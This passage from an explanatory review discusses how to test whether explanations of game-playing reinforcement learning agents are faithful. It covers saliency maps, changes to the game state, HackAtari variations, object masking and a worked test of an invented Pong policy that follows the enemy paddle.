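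They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone, while missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Dividing the score this way is reasonable, but it doesn't help an applicant decide which entry to check for errors.

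By the same reasoning, a developer who is about to change the Pong enemy needs to know what the agent depends on, so comprehensiveness is the better criterion. The advice is sound, but researchers can usually justify whichever criterion favours their own method, so they should choose one before they see the results.

### Which of the agent's outputs should change?

Shanklin and colleagues consider models that make single predictions. Researchers studying agents also have to choose whether to test an explanation against the action, the action probabilities, the value estimate or the return over an episode.

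In the usual Pong state, removing either the ball or the enemy paddle leaves the more likely action unchanged, so a test that records only that action gives both objects a comprehensiveness of 0. A test that records the action's probability gives the enemy paddle a higher score than the ball.

Huber and colleagues' results show a similar difference between value and action. With black covering, SARFA had the best results for the advantage in three of the four games but never for the Q-value. In the maps they inspected, SARFA never marked the on-screen score, while the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but it rarely helps an agent decide where to move. It therefore belongs in an explanation of the value estimate but probably not in one of the action.

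Measuring the return can give yet another result. If the enemy paddle's height were wrong for a single frame, the Pong agent might lose nothing because it could correct its course in the next one, but it could lose the game if the height were wrong in every frame. The road sign in the earlier example changes the car's action but not its return.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes return-based tests like StateMask's for both features and time steps. Attackers can also exploit explanations. The survey reports that interfering with 10% of an agent's steps can greatly reduce its reward, and that attacks do more damage when they rely on more faithful explanations.

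### Can the network handle the changed input?

In any test that alters the input, the output may change only because the altered input is unfamiliar to the network. When Xiong and colleagues masked pixels in Pong, even hiding the ones ranked least important usually changed the agent's action. With the best of five ranking methods, the action stayed the same only 17% of the time, averaged over different amounts of masking. The unfamiliarity of the masked images probably explains at least some of these changes.

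*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition to the definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict the effects of a chosen set of changes to within a stated tolerance, which the researchers call agreement. The network's training must also have included the changed inputs or otherwise prepared the network for them, which they call validity. To meet this condition, they hide random words behind a mask symbol while training their language model, Steerling-8B. Researchers can then hide a word later without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

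Few game-playing agents have had such training. The condition seems right for states that the game can't produce, such as the chess positions without a king that Puri and colleagues rule out.

The condition is harder to accept for states that are possible but rare. Applied strictly, it would rule out the test that exposed the invented policy's shortcut, because an agent trained on ordinary games would hardly ever have seen the ball at 20 with the enemy paddle at 58. But the agent would have to act if that state did occur in a game, so a developer needs to know how it would respond.

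*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* treats the results of state edits as faithful by construction because they come from the policy itself. This is correct for claims about the edited state. Using the result to explain the action in the original state also requires assuming that the network handles the two states in similar ways.

Designers could follow Madsen and colleagues and hide features at random during an agent's training. Removing a feature would then be a valid test, but the training would also change the policy. A Pong agent that often couldn't see the enemy would have to learn to follow the ball. Such training might well produce a better agent, but it can't show what an existing agent relies on. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) points out that edits to pixels are not natural changes to the game state, so another option is to change the game instead of the image.

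### What ratings measure

Asking people which explanation they prefer, as in the HEX-RL study, avoids these difficulties but doesn't measure faithfulness. A rating depends on the explanation and on what the person already believes, so it can stay the same when the policy changes. In the usual state, the invented Pong policy moves down with probability 0.974, and the version with swapped coefficients with probability 0.981. The explanation "because the ball was below" is mostly true of one agent and mostly false of the other, but a spectator would have no reason to rate it differently.

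*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* shows that the gap between plausibility and faithfulness can be large. Its benchmark uses Crafter, an open-world survival game, and three agents trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. Language models answered questions about these agents in 41 situations. An evaluating model turned each answer into five predictions of what the agent would do if the state changed in a certain way, and the researchers checked the predictions by running the agent.

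| How the language model wrote its explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| From general knowledge alone | 14% | 0.99 |
| With saliency and similar tools, in a fixed sequence of steps | 17% | 0.99 |
| The same, then reflecting on the draft and revising it | 18% | 0.96 |
| The same, then testing the draft's claims on the agent | 46% | 0.97 |

A language model also graded fluency, so these scores are only a proxy for human opinion. The first three kinds of explanation read well but mostly led to wrong predictions. Reflection hardly helped, but checking claims against the agent more than doubled accuracy. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the test questions depend on the explanation, so one that makes simple claims may get easier questions.

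One way to measure faithfulness is to ask people to predict what an agent will do and check their predictions against its actual behaviour, but the test cases must be ones where common sense fails. The same paper tested explanations of a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A language model without any explanation tools scored 78% at predicting how changes to a case would shift the program's output, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers retrained the program without its most important feature, the number of prior crimes, the score fell to 54%. The model's earlier success apparently came largely from common sense about how such a program would behave.

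## Do explanations hold when the game is changed?

Covering the enemy paddle with a grey patch produces an image that would never appear in a game of Pong, whereas moving the paddle inside the game and rendering the result produces one the agent could see during play.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen explain the difference between changing a game's pixels and changing its state. The state includes things like the positions of the ball and paddles. A fixed drawing procedure turns the state into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into action scores. Most saliency methods alter the pixels after the game has drawn them, so the picture may no longer match any state. If researchers change the state instead, the same procedure draws the new picture, so it still matches a state.

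Changing the game's state also matches how most explanations are worded. For example, "The agent went down because the enemy paddle was below it" refers to the paddle and implies something about what the agent would do if the paddle were elsewhere. Changing pixels may not alter anything the explanation mentions.

### Three kinds of change

Atrey and colleagues sort changes by what they alter. The concept in the table is whatever the explanation is about.

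| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept | Example in Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Blur the image around the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Turn the whole position upside down |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes too | Move the agent's own paddle to see whether it follows the ball |

If the explanation is right, we can predict how the policy will respond to a semantics-preserving change. In the usual Pong state, the invented policy moves down with probability 0.974. Turning the position upside down puts the ball 20 units above the agent's paddle and the enemy 18 units above it. The policy then moves up with probability 0.974, as expected if it steers towards other objects.

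A fat-hand change alters more than the investigator intended. Suppose an investigator moves the agent's paddle from 40 to 59, one unit above the ball, and P(down) falls to 0.46. The move also puts the paddle one unit below the enemy's, and that gap accounts for 90% of the change in z. An investigator who overlooked it could wrongly conclude that the agent stopped because it had reached the ball.

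### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers to see how researchers used saliency maps, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 came with further evidence.

One of the three tests involved a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned to surface for oxygen. Its developers ran more games and found that it mostly suffocated. The other two tests changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers added a pellet next to a route the agent knew from training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. Both results fit the suspicion that the agents had memorised their moves.

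The untested claims include Greydanus and colleagues' interpretation of their Pong agent's winning shot. Others are hard to test. For example, one paper reported that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal, and it is unclear what experiment could show that the agent was not celebrating.

Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every such claim into the same form:

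{things} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

The third part is the most useful because it commits the claim to something an observer can check.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

They then tested three claims of their own on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games that lets researchers set any part of the game's state.

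In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly, and agents are commonly said to learn to aim for tunnels. The saliency map was bright at a tunnel, but the brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. If the agent had learned to aim for tunnels, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways. It grew stronger when the bricks moved right and faded when they moved left, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern.

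This undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels, but it doesn't rule out that behaviour, because the test compares one saliency map with another. Recording where the agent sent the ball would have tested the behaviour directly.

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, in four ways, and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples.

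| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between change in reward and change in saliency |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 |
| New random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.12 |

The agent earned less under these changes, usually because it died early, yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. Even the strongest of the four correlations accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The paper's text calls only one of them statistically significant, but its table shows three. The saliency map correctly marked the score as important, since the agent played worse when the number was altered. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or about to die, so it could not show how the agent used the number.

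The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. A negative value means that an enemy was more salient when it was closer. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04.

In ordinary play, the blurring method showed closer enemies as slightly more salient. All five correlations between distance and salience were between −0.32 and −0.19, although Atrey and colleagues conclude that there was essentially no relation. When they moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 with no consistent direction. Something other than distance probably produced most of the original pattern, and only the intervention could reveal this.

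They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but don't explain it, because a hypothesis suggested by a map still has to be tested by experiment. The study covers only two games and one training method, which is too little to judge saliency maps in general, but it does show that a sensible reading of a map can be wrong. Saulières still refers readers to this study for its analysis of the maps.

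### What carries over to named features

All of these agents took images as input, so a person had to decide that a bright patch meant "tunnel" or "enemy". A symbolic encoding removes that step because its inputs already have names, but researchers still need to test whether those inputs affect the agent's decisions as the explanation claims.

An investigator who changes a number in the feature list without changing the game can also create a distorted input. If the list covers two frames and only the current enemy height changes from 58 to 20, the enemy paddle seems to have jumped 38 units in one frame. If the list also includes the gap between ball and enemy, that gap now contradicts the heights. Moving the paddle in the game and letting the encoding program measure the result avoids the contradiction. Holding the paddle in its new place for a few frames removes the jump.

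The order of objects in a feature list should make no difference to an agent. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* by shuffling the object lists given to Atari agents. Agents with a simple network lost 85% to 93% of their performance, so what they had learned about "the ball" was about whatever occupied a certain place in the list. Transformers were unaffected because their design ignores the order.

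Then they added the same offset to every position. Agents that received screen coordinates lost 44% to 50%, while agents that received positions relative to the player lost 5% or less. The invented Pong policy uses only gaps between objects, so it would pass this test perfectly while still copying the enemy.

### Making the games easier

An agent that fails in a harder version of its game may just lack the skill, so failure in an easier version is more informative. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore released HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, most of them meant as simplifications. Because the games' original program code isn't public, HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory during play.

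For Pong, they found the byte that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever this byte shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the enemy paddle to its previous height. This "lazy enemy" stands still until the agent hits the ball, so its height no longer follows the ball's while the agent is positioning its own paddle.

They tested six kinds of agents that learn from pixels on 17 games and their variations, without further training on the variations. For 15 games, they also asked people to practise the original for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15, and then play one variation for 15. The table shows typical scores before and after the change for three of the agents and for the people.

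| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

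People improved on 13 of the 15 games and did worse on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the pixel agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

The human comparison is weaker evidence for Pong than it looks. People lost heavily in both versions, and the ranges of their scores overlap. They also always played the variation last, so practice may explain some of their gains in every game. The main reason to call the lazy enemy a simplification is its design, because an opponent that stands still for half of each rally should be easier to beat.

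The drops in score show that the agents depended on something the variations removed, but not what it was. Blüml and colleagues go further and interpret the drops as proof that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. In Kangaroo, however, removing the monkeys takes away the points that agents earn by punching them, so the drop reveals a bad strategy rather than a misleading cue. When a colour change in River Raid cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, the network may simply have been unable to handle the new colours. The Pong result is easier to interpret because the variation changes little besides the enemy's movement, and hiding the enemy had already reduced SCoBots and deep agents to about the level of random play.

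Agents that receive objects instead of pixels did better, and changes of colour hardly affected them. SCoBots' decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. However, most changes to gameplay still hurt all the object-based agents badly.

Later results suggest that the choice of coordinates matters as much as the choice of objects. On HackAtari variations of ten games, Derstroff and colleagues found that agents using screen coordinates lost 30% with a transformer and 62% with a simpler network. With positions relative to the player, the losses were 4% and 7%. Their pixel agent also lost 7%, far less than the pixel agents in the 2025 study, so these averages must depend heavily on which games and variations are tested and how the loss is measured.

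### Hiding everything except the objects

Blurring an object shows what a trained agent does without it. Another approach is to remove the background before training, so that the agent never learns to use it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OCCAM, in which a program finds the objects in each frame and blacks out everything else. Despite the word "attention" in the paper's title, OCCAM has no learned attention weights.

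The experiments compared four ways of representing objects in the agent's input. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks replace every object with a white box, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type on a separate map. PPO agents were trained on each of these inputs, on ordinary images, and on a symbolic list of object properties such as position and size. Pong scores range from −21 (losing every point) to 21 (winning every point).

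| Input | Normal game | Lazy enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| Symbolic list | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agent with the symbolic list did worst, although its input is the easiest to explain in words. Naming the features evidently does not stop an agent from relying on the wrong one. The list gives the enemy's height as a single number, as easy to use as the ball's, and nothing in the normal game penalises the agent for using it.

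Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masked agents learned to use the ball because their networks process neighbouring parts of the image together, and the ball touches the paddle. This can't be the whole explanation, since the agent with ordinary images had the same kind of network and Pong's background is almost blank. Still, the masked agents won every point without seeing the enemy, and unlike with SCoBots, nobody had to remove the enemy from their training.

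The benefits extended to colour changes in other games. When the researchers recoloured the fighters in Boxing, the score of the agent using ordinary images fell from 96 to −2, while that of the agent using binary masks fell only from 99 to 96. Changing the rules, however, hurt every agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all of them scored 30 or more in normal traffic but below 8 when all the cars were stopped.

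Masking can even make agents depend on something new. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, and the masks remove the river from view. The masked agents still scored about 8,000, as much as the agent that could see the river. When the researchers replaced the river with a straight channel, the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,900, while the agent with ordinary images still scored 6,689. The masked agents had probably memorised the river's course. A saliency map of their input could not have shown this, because the masks had removed the river from that input.

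The size of a drop also depends on how researchers run the test. Both 2025 studies took their DQN and C51 agents from the same public collection. Against the lazy enemy, C51's score fell from 5 to −13 in the HackAtari study but only from 20.8 to 18 in the OCCAM study, probably because only the HackAtari study let the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

### Testing a claim about the Pong agent

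The invented Pong policy shows how to test an explanation by changing the game. The first step is to write the claim in the recommended form, along with its main rival:

- The enemy paddle is salient ⇒ the agent has learned to steer towards the enemy's height, resulting in its paddle going where the enemy's goes.
- The ball is salient ⇒ the agent has learned to steer towards the ball's height, resulting in its paddle going where the ball goes.

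Next, the investigator needs states in which the two claims predict different moves. These rarely occur in ordinary play, so the investigator has to create them by moving the enemy paddle away from the ball. The investigator writes down the predictions before running the agent, because otherwise it is too easy to explain whatever happens. In the table, the agent's own paddle stays at 40.

| Ball | Enemy paddle | Ball claim predicts | Enemy claim predicts | Actual P(down) |
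|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | Down | Down | 0.974 |
| 60 | 20 | Down | Up | 0.039 |
| 20 | 58 | Up | Down | 0.945 |
| 20 | 22 | Up | Up | 0.026 |

The enemy claim is right in all four states, while the ball claim is right only in the first and last, which are the kind that occur in ordinary play. The ball still has some influence, so the accurate claim is that the agent mostly follows the enemy.

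Testing a trained network takes more care than testing this formula. The best time to move the enemy paddle is while the ball is flying towards the agent, because the enemy can't affect where the ball arrives. The agent might still have a good reason to respond a little, such as aiming its return away from the enemy, so the investigator should check whether the agent's paddle still reaches the ball, not just whether its action changes. If the agent receives several frames at once, the enemy has to stay in its new place until the old frames have left the input. An agent with a longer memory may need a new game for each test.

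It also helps to change something that neither claim mentions, such as the displayed score. If that disturbs the agent just as much, the agent may only be reacting to an unfamiliar situation, not to the enemy paddle itself. The investigator should repeat the test at many heights, since the Breakout agent's saliency depended on where the tunnel was.

Tools for making these changes are improving. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules or move an object between two steps. HackAtari can only change what the console keeps in memory, which excludes things like the ladders in Kangaroo. The rewritten games are not exact copies, so researchers usually have to train an agent on them before testing it there. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications alter the goal or the best strategy, which makes a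 drop in score hard to interpret.

The last step is to play whole games with the changed enemy. If the lazy enemy stops at 100 and the ball arrives at 60, the invented policy steers its paddle to 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 100 = 96, which is 36 units below the ball, and the agent loses the point. Whole games show whether the shortcut makes the agent lose points, and the four single states show whether the enemy paddle is the cause. If an agent's score falls against the lazy enemy but its moves in the four states follow the ball, the claim that it relies on the enemy paddle is wrong, and something else about the changed game lowered the score.
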